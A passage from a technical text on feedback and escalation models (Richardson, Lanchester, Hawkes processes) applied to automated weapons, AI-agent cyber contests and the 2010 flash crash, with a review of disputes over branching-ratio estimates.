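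A stricter ratchet keeps every increase until somebody orders a reduction. With the S-shaped response, events that are harmless on their own can then add up. Ten false alarms, each adding one interceptor per side, would take the lines from 5 to the tipping point at 15. The eleventh would start a runaway, although it was no larger than the others. Investigators who looked only at that last alarm would miss most of the cause.

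### Ceilings

The limit of 40 launches a minute ends a runaway only once every launcher is working at full speed. A magazine limits the total number of launches instead of their rate. In the earlier straight-line runaway, both lines are at rest with five interceptors when new software raises k and l to 1.2. If each line has 400 stored interceptors that it can use only once, both magazines are empty after 10.7 minutes, by which time each side is launching nearly 100 a minute. Doubling the stock to 800 each extends the runaway by three minutes, to 13.7, and almost doubles the peak, to about 180 a minute.

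Escalation ends more dangerously when stocks are unequal. If only one side starts with 800, it still has about 400 left when its rival runs out. The ceiling then stops the mutual escalation by leaving one line defenceless against the other.

A ceiling also has to apply to the right quantity. For the interceptors, a cap on all launches would stop a runaway, but a cap on patrols would not, because the loop gain doesn't depend on g and h. Faria and Martynyuk suggest that a finite supply of hatred offers a chance of stability, but the upper limit in their model is on the hostility terms, which correspond to g and h.

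### Losses

So far no interceptor has destroyed another. Lanchester's equations, written to describe battles, contain nothing but destruction. Fradkov (2022), in *Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions*, gives the simplest form, under the joint name of Osipov and Lanchester:

R′ = −αG

G′ = −βR

R and G are the numbers of units on the two sides, α is the rate at which one G unit destroys R units, and β is the rate at which one R unit destroys G units. During the battle, βR² − αG² stays constant because its rate of change is −2αβRG + 2αβRG, which is zero. If the units are equally effective, a side that starts with 100 units against 80 therefore has √(100² − 80²) = 60 left when the other side has none.

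In this model, the total on the field shrinks while the difference between equally effective sides grows. In a Richardson runaway between identical lines, by contrast, the part of a disturbance that both lines share grows and the difference between them fades. Adding losses to the interceptor lines therefore reduces the danger of runaway growth but can cause an imbalance between the sides to widen.

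Suppose that in the runaway pair each interceptor shoots down 0.3 rival interceptors a minute. The first side's equation becomes:

x′ = 1.2y − 0.3y − x + 1

The effective reaction coefficient is 0.9, the loop gain is 0.81, and each line settles at ten interceptors. The losses have prevented the runaway, but even in this stable state each side launches 13 interceptors a minute and loses three of them, or 180 an hour, until the stocks run out.

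The result depends on how the software responds to losses. If it launches two replacements for every interceptor shot down, the effective coefficient is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 1.5, and the gain rises to 2.25. A designer might add this rule to keep the defence at full strength, but losses would then add to the escalation instead of slowing it.

When fire is very effective, the gap between the lines grows, as in Lanchester's model. With the original k of 0.8, this happens if each interceptor destroys more than 1.8 rivals a minute. A chance lead of one interceptor then tends to widen until the weaker line is gone.

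Fire may also destroy launchers, in which case k falls as the battle goes on. Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, distinguish combat models with constant coefficients from those in which the coefficients depend on the number of fighters or on their surroundings. Modelling launcher losses requires the second kind, because a gain calculated before the first salvo may not apply after it.

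These losses weaken the reply, but they also give an advantage to whoever fires first. Under Lanchester's equations, two equal forces of 100 launchers each would wear each other down to nothing. If one destroys 33 of the other's launchers before the battle starts, it finishes with about 74 of its own. In Schelling's first model, this advantage raises h and lowers the limit 1 − h, so a smaller chance of a mistaken attack is enough to make both sides shoot.

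The incentive to strike first weakens when surprise is unreliable. If h is 0.5 and a surprise attack works only half the time, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Schelling points out that if two gunmen were both sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain anything by drawing first. Losses make an exchange more likely to start but less likely to keep growing. An analyst who includes only the second effect will be too optimistic.

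### Soft and hard loss of stability

When both sides act on old information about both lines, the original pair begins to swing once the delay passes 52 seconds. In the straight-line equations, the swings then grow forever, which is impossible for real forces. Mathematicians call the change from a steady level to a cycle a Hopf bifurcation, and the shape of the bent responses determines how severe it is.

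Close to the limit, Faria and Martynyuk reduce the whole system to one equation for the size of the swing, r:

r′ = K₁μr + K₂r³

Here μ is the amount by which the delay exceeds its limit, and K₁ is always positive. If K₂ is negative, the last term limits the swing, which stops growing at r = √(K₁μ/|K₂|). A delay just over the limit then produces a small, lasting cycle, which is called a soft loss of stability.

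If K₂ is positive, the last term pushes the swing further out, so the lines have no small cycle to settle into once the delay passes the limit. Even below the limit, any swing larger than √(K₁|μ|/K₂) will grow, and this threshold shrinks to zero as the delay approaches the limit. This is a hard loss, and it resembles the tipping point in that only small disturbances fade.

The sign of K₂ depends on how the responses curve near the resting level. Faria and Martynyuk expect a soft loss if hostility grows more slowly as arsenals become very large, and a hard loss if it grows faster and faster. The interceptor lines show why. With a delay of one minute, the swings in the opposed part of a disturbance grow if its correction exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, per minute. Here the correction starts at 1.8, so the swings grow at first. If the correction weakens for larger errors, they stop growing when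 its average strength falls to roughly 1.57.

Suppose that the correction becomes stronger for larger errors and the delay is only 45 seconds. Small swings fade because the correction stays below the limit at that delay, which is about 2.1 per minute. A shock large enough to push the average correction above that limit would still set off growing swings, so testing the pair with only small disturbances would not reveal this instability.

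Faria and Martynyuk describe the hard case as a "powder keg" that ends in exponential escalation. That goes beyond their theorem, which covers only small swings near the resting level, assumes responses that bend equally in both directions, and does not show where a growing swing ends. In the interceptor lines, a launch ceiling could turn the growth into a large cycle, which might continue even after engineers brought the delay back under the limit.

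### Chaos

Some curved models neither settle, run away nor repeat. Chaos, in the mathematical sense, is behaviour that follows exact rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can predict it for long. The standard example is the logistic map:

yₙ₊₁ = 4βyₙ(1 − yₙ)

The level y lies between 0 and 1, n counts the rounds, and β sets the strength of the response. A moderate level produces a high one in the next round, and a very high level produces a low one. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, describe four regimes. The level settles when β is below 0.75, alternates between stable values from 0.75 to 0.862, goes through an increasing number of cycles from 0.862 to 0.892, and is chaotic above 0.892.

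In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein applied a model of this type to arms races and suggested that war breaks out when a race stops being predictable. He fitted it to defence spending shortly before the Second World War, with France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. Faber and Koppelaar report that only two of the 12 resulting equations lay outside the stable regime: the Soviet response to Germany, which was chaotic, and the Soviet response to Italy, which alternated between stable values.

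Each equation rested on only two observations, so Faber and Koppelaar consider the estimates almost wholly unreliable. They also object that Saperstein never tested whether chaotic races lead to war more often than stable ones. Siegfried Grossmann and Gottfried Mayer-Kress refined the model in 1989 and found in simulations that chaos set in more sharply and at lower values of β, but they too did not settle how well the model matched real arms races.

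Later work still assumed a link between chaos and war. Saperstein (1994), in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, uses unpredictability in a deterministic model as a paradigm for crisis instability. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) finds complicated behaviour only when neither nation has an absolute advantage in both its level of arms and its ability to pay for them. It then applies a method for stabilising chaotic systems to the model. The assumption is weak because an arms race can be predictable and still dangerous, for example if it grows by exactly 20 per cent a year.

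A model of two automated forces cannot produce chaos if it tracks only two counts that change continuously, without delay or varying outside inputs, whatever the shape of the response curves. Chaos is also impossible if the two forces take turns, each reply replaces the last one, and both always answer more fire with more fire. A chaotic exchange would need some further feature, such as a reply that shrinks when the rival's fire becomes very heavy, a long delay or a third force.

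Where those conditions hold, chaos can make even a brief exchange unpredictable. In the logistic map with β at 1, two cases that start at 0.300 and 0.303, a difference of 1 per cent, reach 0.32 and 0.15 after six rounds, and 0.87 and 0.50 after seven. With half-second rounds, a forecast of the level of fire would be useless in under four seconds. The level would still never exceed 1, so an analyst could state the worst case but could not predict when it would occur.

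In the straight-line runaway, a 1 per cent error in the starting count never exceeds 1 per cent of the total. Errors in the estimated gain compound and are the larger obstacle to forecasting the runaways that matter most here. Better measurements of the response rules would reduce those errors. In a chaotic exchange, however, even perfect knowledge of the rules would extend the forecast by only a few rounds unless the starting counts were also extremely precise.

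## Opponents that back down, anticipate or learn

So far, each interceptor line has responded to more launches by launching more itself. Many strategists would object that a real adversary chooses its response. It may back down when it faces a stronger force, strike first, or change its rules after watching its rival. Richardson's equations can represent backing down just by changing a sign.

### When a side backs down

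Suppose the second line cuts its launch rate by 0.8 per minute for every rival interceptor in the air. Its reaction coefficient l is then −0.8, while the first line still has k = 0.8. The loop gain is −0.64. Because kl is negative, kl stays below ab however strongly the sides react. The growth rates are −1 ± 0.8i per minute, where the imaginary part means a disturbance oscillates as it fades. Extra launches by the first line reduce launches by the second, so the first line has fewer interceptors to respond to.

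The table compares this pair with others that have the same patrols and recall rates.

| k | l | Loop gain | Resting levels | A disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 and 5 | shared surplus halves in 3.5 minutes |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 | 1.1 and 0.1 | halves in 42 seconds, with swings |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 and 0.6 | one side's lead halves in 3.5 minutes |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | one side's lead doubles in 3.5 minutes |

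When both coefficients are negative, their product is positive again, so the pair can be unstable, but in a different way from a runaway. In the last row, a shared surplus disappears quickly while any lead widens, until one line keeps a single interceptor up and the other stays on the ground. Neither side fights, but chance decides which one controls the border, so each has a reason to launch first. The gain of 1.44 is not enough to distinguish this outcome from a runaway.

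Delay is more destabilising when exactly one of k and l is negative. If both are positive and the loop gain is below 1, the pair stays stable however old each side's information about the other is. If one is negative, stability at every delay requires the absolute value of kl to be less than ab. With k at 2.4 and l at −0.6, the pair is stable without delay, but its swings grow once each side's information is more than about 89 seconds old. The second line then retreats in response to launches that the first has already stopped making, and returns just as the first is building up again.

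A fixed negative coefficient means that a side retreats from even a single rival interceptor. In *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson treated submission as something that depends on the gap between the sides:

x′ = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − ax + g

The coefficient σ measures submissiveness. The first side reacts as before when the two sides are equal, less when it is behind, and negatively when it is far behind. If σ is 0.05, its reaction reaches zero when the rival is 20 interceptors ahead.

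This type of submission does not prevent a runaway between equals, because the bracket equals 1 whenever x = y. If both runaway lines, with k and l at 1.2, follow the rule, they climb together at first and any small lead shrinks. Once each has about 18 interceptors up, a lead starts to widen, and eventually the weaker line recalls all its interceptors. The stronger line then has nothing to react to, so it recalls its interceptors too. The weaker line starts launching again when the stronger line's count drops below about 21, which takes less than a minute from a peak of 50.

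### Spirals and deterrence

There is an old dispute about whether threats provoke or restrain rival states. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out both possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, presents them as opposing explanations of how wars start. In a reaction equation, the two explanations differ in the sign of l.

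| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a threat | the rival becomes more aggressive | the rival complies |
| Effect of a concession | the rival calms down | the rival demands more |
| Sign of l | positive | negative |
| Mistake that leads to war | a state expects punishment to work | a state expects appeasement to work, and the rival then ignores its later threats |
| The rival's aims | limited, or the rival doesn't see itself as an aggressor | large, and the rival knows it |
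| The rival's claims | legitimate, at least in its own eyes | illegitimate, and the rival knows it |
| The rival's strength | weak | strong, so it assumes that its threats won the concession |
| What it demands | adds little to its power | makes further gains easier |

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as a conflict that expands through positive feedback, which corresponds to two positive coefficients. One type begins when a state takes measures for its own security, knowing that they also threaten others.

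One explanation in the MIT notes is that states wrongly expect others to give in to threats. In the model, this means getting the sign of l wrong. Suppose, in the interceptor example, that the first side believes its rival backs down and raises k from 0.8 to 1.8 to look tougher. If l really is −0.8, the rival's resting level falls from 0.12 interceptors to 0.08. If l is +0.8, the loop gain rises to 1.44 and both sides' interceptor numbers keep growing.

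A heavier patrol is a safer way to deter a rival whose response is uncertain. With k still at 0.8, raising the patrol rate g from 1 to 1.25 launches a minute grounds the rival if l is −0.8. If l is +0.8, both lines rise from 5 interceptors to about 5.6, and the gain doesn't change. Larger increases are riskier, because patrols alone can push a pair into escalation if it reacts more steeply above ten interceptors.

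The conditions in the table concern what people believe about their own aims and those of others. A launch program has no such beliefs, but its designers do, and before the crisis they set the sign of its response, which determines whether it escalates or backs down. The sign can also depend on the situation, and incidents on the Korean border have led to both outcomes.

### Reacting to what comes next

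A side that anticipates responds to where its rival will be, not where it is. The simplest version extends the rival's current trend T minutes ahead:

x′ = k(y + Ty′) − ax + g

If both lines use this rule, a shared disturbance changes at the rate (k − a)/(1 − kT), provided kT is less than 1. With k = 0.8 and T = 30 seconds, the rate goes from −0.2 to −0.33 per minute. The lines settle sooner because each detects that the other is already standing down. With k = 1.2, the same rule raises the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.5 per minute, and the disturbance doubles in 1.4 minutes instead of 3.5.

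Looking further ahead can destabilise even the original pair. The term Ty′ creates a second loop, in which each side's launch rate responds directly to changes in the other's. If the first line speeds up by one launch a minute, the second speeds up by lT, and the first then speeds up by another klT². If klT² exceeds 1, the changes grow as fast as the computers can exchange them. The original lines reach this point when T exceeds 75 seconds, although the ordinary loop gain is still 0.64.

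### When speed rewards the first strike

Anticipation can also lead a side to shoot first, and the same head start is far more valuable when weapons are faster. Suppose two forces have 100 launchers each, and every launcher destroys 0.3 enemy launchers a minute. By Lanchester's equations, a side that opens fire one second early destroys half a launcher before the enemy responds and wins the battle with about 10 left. If each launcher destroys 0.3 a second instead, the side that fires one second early destroys 30 launchers in that time and finishes with about 71.

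According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examines stability through two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control over choices in battle. Horowitz has also warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

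Speed is destabilising because states fear a quick defeat. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state may worry about losing a conventional war before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson expects drone swarms to increase this "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure between nuclear-armed powers.

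Speed does not have to produce this result. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so both have reasons not to hand decisions to software they cannot fully test. War plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat. Faster detection can even give leaders more time, if they use the seconds it saves to think. For Horowitz, the deciding condition is a state's confidence that it could retaliate after absorbing an attack, known as a second strike. A state needs dangerous automation less as that confidence grows.

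However, Horowitz expects early periods of hype in which users trust a technology more than its performance warrants, followed by periods in which they trust it too little. He also acknowledges that there is no evidence yet to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic arguments about nuclear forces. For two drone swarms within seconds of each other, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, the pessimistic argument looks stronger, because neither side can count on a second strike unless it keeps a reserve out of range.

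### Deriving the rule from each side's aims

Richardson's equations assume a rule for how each side responds, while a differential game derives the rule from what each side wants. Both sides continuously influence the same situation, such as the number of interceptors over a border, and each tries to get the best total result over the exchange. At a solution, neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

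A simplified version without time shows how a side's aims affect its reply ratio. Suppose the first side has x interceptors in the air and its rival has y. The first side wants to minimize the sum of ½cx², the burden of keeping its interceptors in the air, and ½w(y − x)², the penalty for having a different number from its rival. If it takes y as given, its best choice is x = wy/(w + c). When w is four times c, the reply ratio is 0.8, the same as for the original lines. A side that cares less about parity would have a lower ratio.

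Suppose the first side can predict how its rival will respond to its choice. The rival keeps one interceptor in the air, plus 0.8 for each one the first side keeps up. If the first side ignores this response, it settles at 2.2 interceptors and the rival at 2.8. If it takes the response into account, it keeps only 0.7 in the air, the rival keeps about 1.6, and the first side's total cost falls by 44 per cent. Prediction reduces escalation here, whereas it sped up the runaway escalation in the trend-following version.

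The calculation works only if the first side is right about its rival. A rival that wants to seize territory might treat the smaller force as an opportunity, which would make the first side's restraint a mistake. A differential game therefore requires an estimate of the rival's aims and costs as well as its weapons. Fixed response rules require less, since an observer can in principle measure a rule from behaviour without knowing its purpose. But the measurement may stop being valid once the rival realises that it would benefit from changing its behaviour.

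### A race between attack and defence

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve use Richardson-type equations to model a contest between cyber attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. They state that their model is not a differential game, because neither side revises its strategy during the race. They do not solve the full game, and they describe the attacker's objective, costs and capability as unknown.

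Their model has two quantities. The attacker's capability is a, and P is the defender's stock of prevention, such as dangerous permissions that it has removed from its systems:

a′ = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

P′ = π − ξa

Here μ is how fast capability grows without prevention, δ is how fast it decays, and θ is how strongly prevention slows its growth. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate π (a coefficient here, not 3.14), and each unit of attacker capability opens new weaknesses at the rate ξ. Nagaraj and Lee assume that μ is larger than δ and that P cannot fall below zero.

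The two quantities balance at a = π/ξ and P = ln(μ/δ)/θ. Near that point, more prevention reduces the attacker's growth and more attacker capability erodes prevention, so both reaction coefficients are negative. Neither quantity has its own restraint there, so in Richardson's notation ab is zero while kl is positive, which makes the balance always unstable.

With the illustrative values μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, the balance is at a = 0.6 and P = 1.61. A departure from it typically grows at a rate of 0.173, doubling in four units of time. A boundary runs through the balance point. On one side, prevention gets ahead and the danger shrinks towards zero. On the other, attackers erode prevention until none is left, and the danger grows without limit. Near the balance point, an extra 0.1 of attacker capability requires about 0.29 more prevention to keep the race on the boundary.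 The defender can move the balance in its favour by raising π or lowering ξ, for instance by separating systems so that one break-in exposes fewer others.

Nagaraj and Lee also compare prevention with detection. If capability grows exponentially, detection has to keep up with its level, and the discounted cost of doing so rises without limit as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Deleting a dangerous capability from a system costs the same however fast attackers improve. They conclude that only prevention reduces irreversible harm. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that detection has no effect on such harm, because their equation for it leaves detection out. The assumption would often be wrong for weapons, since detecting an incoming missile may allow a force to shoot it down.

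The parameters are illustrative, and the most important one, the growth rate of attack capability, has not yet been estimated. But unlike models with fixed coefficients, this model allows each side's actions to change the abilities behind the other side's responses.

### A gain that changes through learning

A force that learns can change its own response rule. SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* describes a 2016 challenge in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought systems that could identify and analyse new enemy signals during operation instead of afterwards. Such a system affects the loop gain if its analysis changes how often or how strongly the force responds.

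Suppose the two interceptor lines pass a stability test with k and l at 0.8. Each line then updates its software daily, raising its reaction coefficient by 2 per cent each time because a slightly stronger response looks safer in the latest data. After 12 updates the loop gain is above 1. If only one side updates, it takes 23. No single change would look alarming, but the test result, which was correct for the original coefficients, no longer applies.

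Learning can also lower the gain, k, if months of harmless patrols teach software that most launches need no response. An enemy could fly patrols until the software stops reacting, and then attack. SIPRI lists data poisoning, in which an opponent corrupts the information a system learns from, among the weaknesses of machine learning.

Frequent testing helps with gradual changes but can miss fast ones. Suppose the lines switch settings every second, so that k is 3 and l is 0.1, then k is 0.1 and l is 3. The gain is always 0.3, and either setting would be stable if it lasted. But interceptors stay up for a minute, so the lines respond to the average of the settings, which is 1.55 on each side. That gives a gain of 2.4, and a shared disturbance doubles in about 75 seconds. Two learning systems might behave similarly if each became more aggressive whenever the other became less so.

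The data can also contain a feedback loop. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a computer program that, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' suspicions, so the program's results reinforced the fears that had shaped its inputs. Interceptor software would face a similar problem if it learned from the rival's launches, because in the original pair four in five of those launches are replies to its own. It could count these replies as growing hostility.

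### What preprogramming changes

When forces are preprogrammed, the objection that opponents can choose how to respond is weakest during the exchange. A fixed program cannot decide to back down or to look further ahead than its code allows. Its coefficient may be negative, or its rule may include a forecast, but engineers can put either into the equations and calculate the result. Learning also cannot change the gain during the engagement unless someone updates the software.

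People's choices still matter before and between exchanges. Leaders decide whether to switch on an automatic mode, and fear of a first strike can influence that decision even if the software never anticipates anything. Designers may also change the rules after each incident.

A state might even preprogram a response so that it has no choice. *Out of the Loop Again* describes an argument, which few scholars endorse, that automated nuclear retaliation could deter a first strike by ensuring a reply even if the attack destroyed the command system. But the threat deters only if opponents can see it, and that is hard to achieve while keeping the software secret.

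The Soviet Union kept its own version secret. Accounts differ on how the system, called Perimeter, worked and whether it was fully deployed. According to Horowitz, most suggest that after detecting a nuclear attack it would have checked for contact with the General Staff, and passed launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. Former Soviet officers have said it was meant to reassure their own leaders that retaliation was guaranteed, so that they could wait when a warning was ambiguous. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect the light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure of explosions on Soviet territory, so a false report of approaching missiles, like the one Petrov received, would not have been enough to trigger it.

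## Measuring the loop in automated financial markets

The coefficients of the two interceptor lines are invented, and armed forces keep the real ones secret. Financial markets are easier to study because trading programs have been reacting to one another within fractions of a second for years, and exchanges record the time of every trade. Economists have used these records to reconstruct a famous crash and to estimate how many price changes are responses to earlier ones.

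### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the 2010 flash crash is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already falling over the Greek debt crisis, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

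The same fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but hold only small positions, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

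A contract that changes hands several times counts towards volume each time, so the program was partly reacting to its own sales. If every contract it sold led to m contracts of trading within a minute, including the original sale, the program would sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute. Its sales would keep growing through this loop alone only if m were above 11. But falling prices could also trigger sales, for instance through stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level.

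| Time, p.m. | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3 per cent in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
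| about 2:51 | The fund's program finishes, with prices rising fast |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The regulators' staff called the rapid passing of contracts between high-frequency traders a "hot-potato" effect. This trading produced high volume but almost no lasting demand. Just before the halt, buy orders waiting in the market had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

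The fall spread to shares through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. The pauses protected each firm but removed the buying that would have restrained the fall. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.

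### Did the fastest traders cause it?

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined CFTC records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured how these accounts' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, then tested whether the relationship changed as the price collapsed.

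The high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour significantly during the crash on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on that day or before. In the 13 minutes before the halt, investors making lasting sales sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors making lasting purchases bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were ever willing to hold. The slower intermediaries, whom Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers, did change their behaviour.

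But normal behaviour can still amplify a fall. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the purchases that used up waiting sell orders at the best price, but 58 per cent of the last 100 such purchases before a price rise. They did much the same with sales before a fall, so they helped push the price in the direction it was about to go. When hardly any buy orders are waiting, the same selling rule moves the price much further. The loop gain therefore rose because each sale had a larger effect on the price, even though the traders' reaction stayed the same.

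Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 draft concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version does not infer causation from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The draft's conclusion still seems the most plausible, because the large sale came from outside the group of high-frequency traders, and they sold about 2,000 contracts just as buyers were disappearing.

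### Estimating a branching ratio from trade times

Researchers measure how strongly a market normally reacts to itself by fitting a Hawkes process to the times of many events, since one crash does not show this. They then calculate the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. The events are usually changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The price of the last trade is less suitable because it jumps between those two offers even when neither has changed.

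The background rate of outside events and the kernel, which is the curve of a past event's influence over time, together give an expected rate λ(t) at every moment. Researchers search for the background rate and kernel that maximise:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

where tᵢ are the times of the recorded events. The first term is large when the model expects a high rate at the moments when events really happened. The second term prevents the fit from simply assuming a high rate all the time. If price changes tend to follow other price changes closely, the best fit has a strong kernel, and the area under the kernel is n.

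Researchers can check the fit by stretching time when the model predicts a high rate of events and compressing it when the predicted rate is low. If the model is right, the events then arrive completely at random, at a constant average rate.

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applied this method to 24 million mid-price changes in the E-mini from 1998 to 2010. It divided trading into windows of 10 to 30 minutes, short enough to treat the background rate as constant, and assumed that influence fades exponentially, as in the interceptor example. The ratio rose from about 0.3 at the start to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as automated trading spread. The average chain therefore grew from 1.4 price changes to between 3.3 and 5. The result disappeared when the times of each day's price changes were randomised without altering their number, so busier trading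 alone did not explain it.

They also compared two days with similar price falls. On 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, the ratio stayed within its usual range. On 6 May it climbed from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, which would lengthen the average chain from fewer than four price changes to 20. It was already abnormally high at 2:30 p.m., before the fund's program started. This looks like an early warning, though two days cannot show how often the same signal would appear without a crash.

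### Why the estimates disagree

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to 1 throughout. They fitted two months of data at a time with a power-law kernel, in which influence fades quickly at first but then lingers for hours or days. On their account, the market had always been close to the limit and automation had only made it react sooner.

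Hardiman and colleagues argued that short windows had created the apparent rise. With their kernel, the share of an event's influence that arrives more than a time T afterwards is (τ₀/T)^ε, where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time and ε is about 0.15. If τ₀ is one second, about 32 per cent of the influence arrives after more than 30 minutes, so a half-hour window can capture at most 0.68 of a true ratio of 1. If τ₀ shrinks to a hundredth of a second, the window can capture up to 0.84, so the measured ratio rises even though the true one has not changed. They tested this by simulating markets with a ratio of exactly 1 and ever-faster reactions. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to the simulated data, they found a similar false rise.

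In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied that long windows cause the opposite error. Suppose news causes ten price changes a minute on one day and 100 a minute on the next, and no price change triggers another. The true ratio is zero. But a model with a constant background rate can fit the busy day only by treating the extra changes as a long chain of responses. In their simulations, mixtures of this kind produced estimates close to 1. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but that correction does not remove differences between days.

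A short window misses slow influence, but over a long one, changing conditions can look like influence. Later work has not solved this problem, though it has weakened the case for a ratio of exactly 1. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, treats that value as a sign of changing conditions, a wrong kernel or a numerical problem. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, let the background rate vary by day and half-hour and still found that the total ratio depended on how finely the background rate varied. Standard statistical tests supported different choices of how finely to vary it.

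Lee also found a problem in the combined price feed for US shares, which gathers quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. When a price moves by one cent, one exchange's update often arrives a fraction of a millisecond before another's, so the feed records two half-cent moves. The model then counts the second as a response to the first. In the heavily traded shares Lee studied, these brief in-between states made up about half of all recorded changes, and the uncorrected data showed roughly three times as much triggering within one second as the corrected data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error does not affect the earlier dispute. A similar error could affect a military model that combined data from several radars and counted one launch twice.

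Lee's solution is to report the triggering that happens within one second and within ten seconds instead of the total. These figures depend much less on the assumed background rate. They are also more relevant to fast conflicts, because an operator who needs 30 seconds to intervene has to know how many responses will arrive in that time. The two sides agree on this narrower question, since Hardiman and colleagues accept that short-term triggering increased as trading became automated.

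Estimates for other markets vary widely. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) gives a ratio of 0.75 for Bitcoin and cites values between 0.4 and 0.7 for commodities such as sugar and wheat. The ratio can also change from moment to moment. *State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling* (2018) finds stronger triggering when buy and sell orders are out of balance, and suggests that high-frequency traders are responsible. A long-run average could therefore look safe even if the ratio is much higher for short periods.

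### Price spikes faster than human reaction

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much smaller crashes in share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted moves of at least 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction, and found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. Events shorter than about a second had a different statistical pattern from longer ones, which the team interpreted as a shift to interactions between machines alone.

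People could not have intervened at this speed, but the speed does not prove that the machines were reacting to one another. One large order can use up all the waiting orders at ten successive prices without any feedback. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon blamed many such events on orders that sweep several exchanges at once, and on the rules that permit them. However, *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) cites evidence that most large jumps in individual shares within a trading day happen without any news.

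### What circuit breakers do

Exchanges can limit trading at several points. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes price bands, which reject orders far from the current price, and a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly.

The halt on 6 May came from a related rule called Stop Logic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it halts trading when a cascade of stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over half a per cent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

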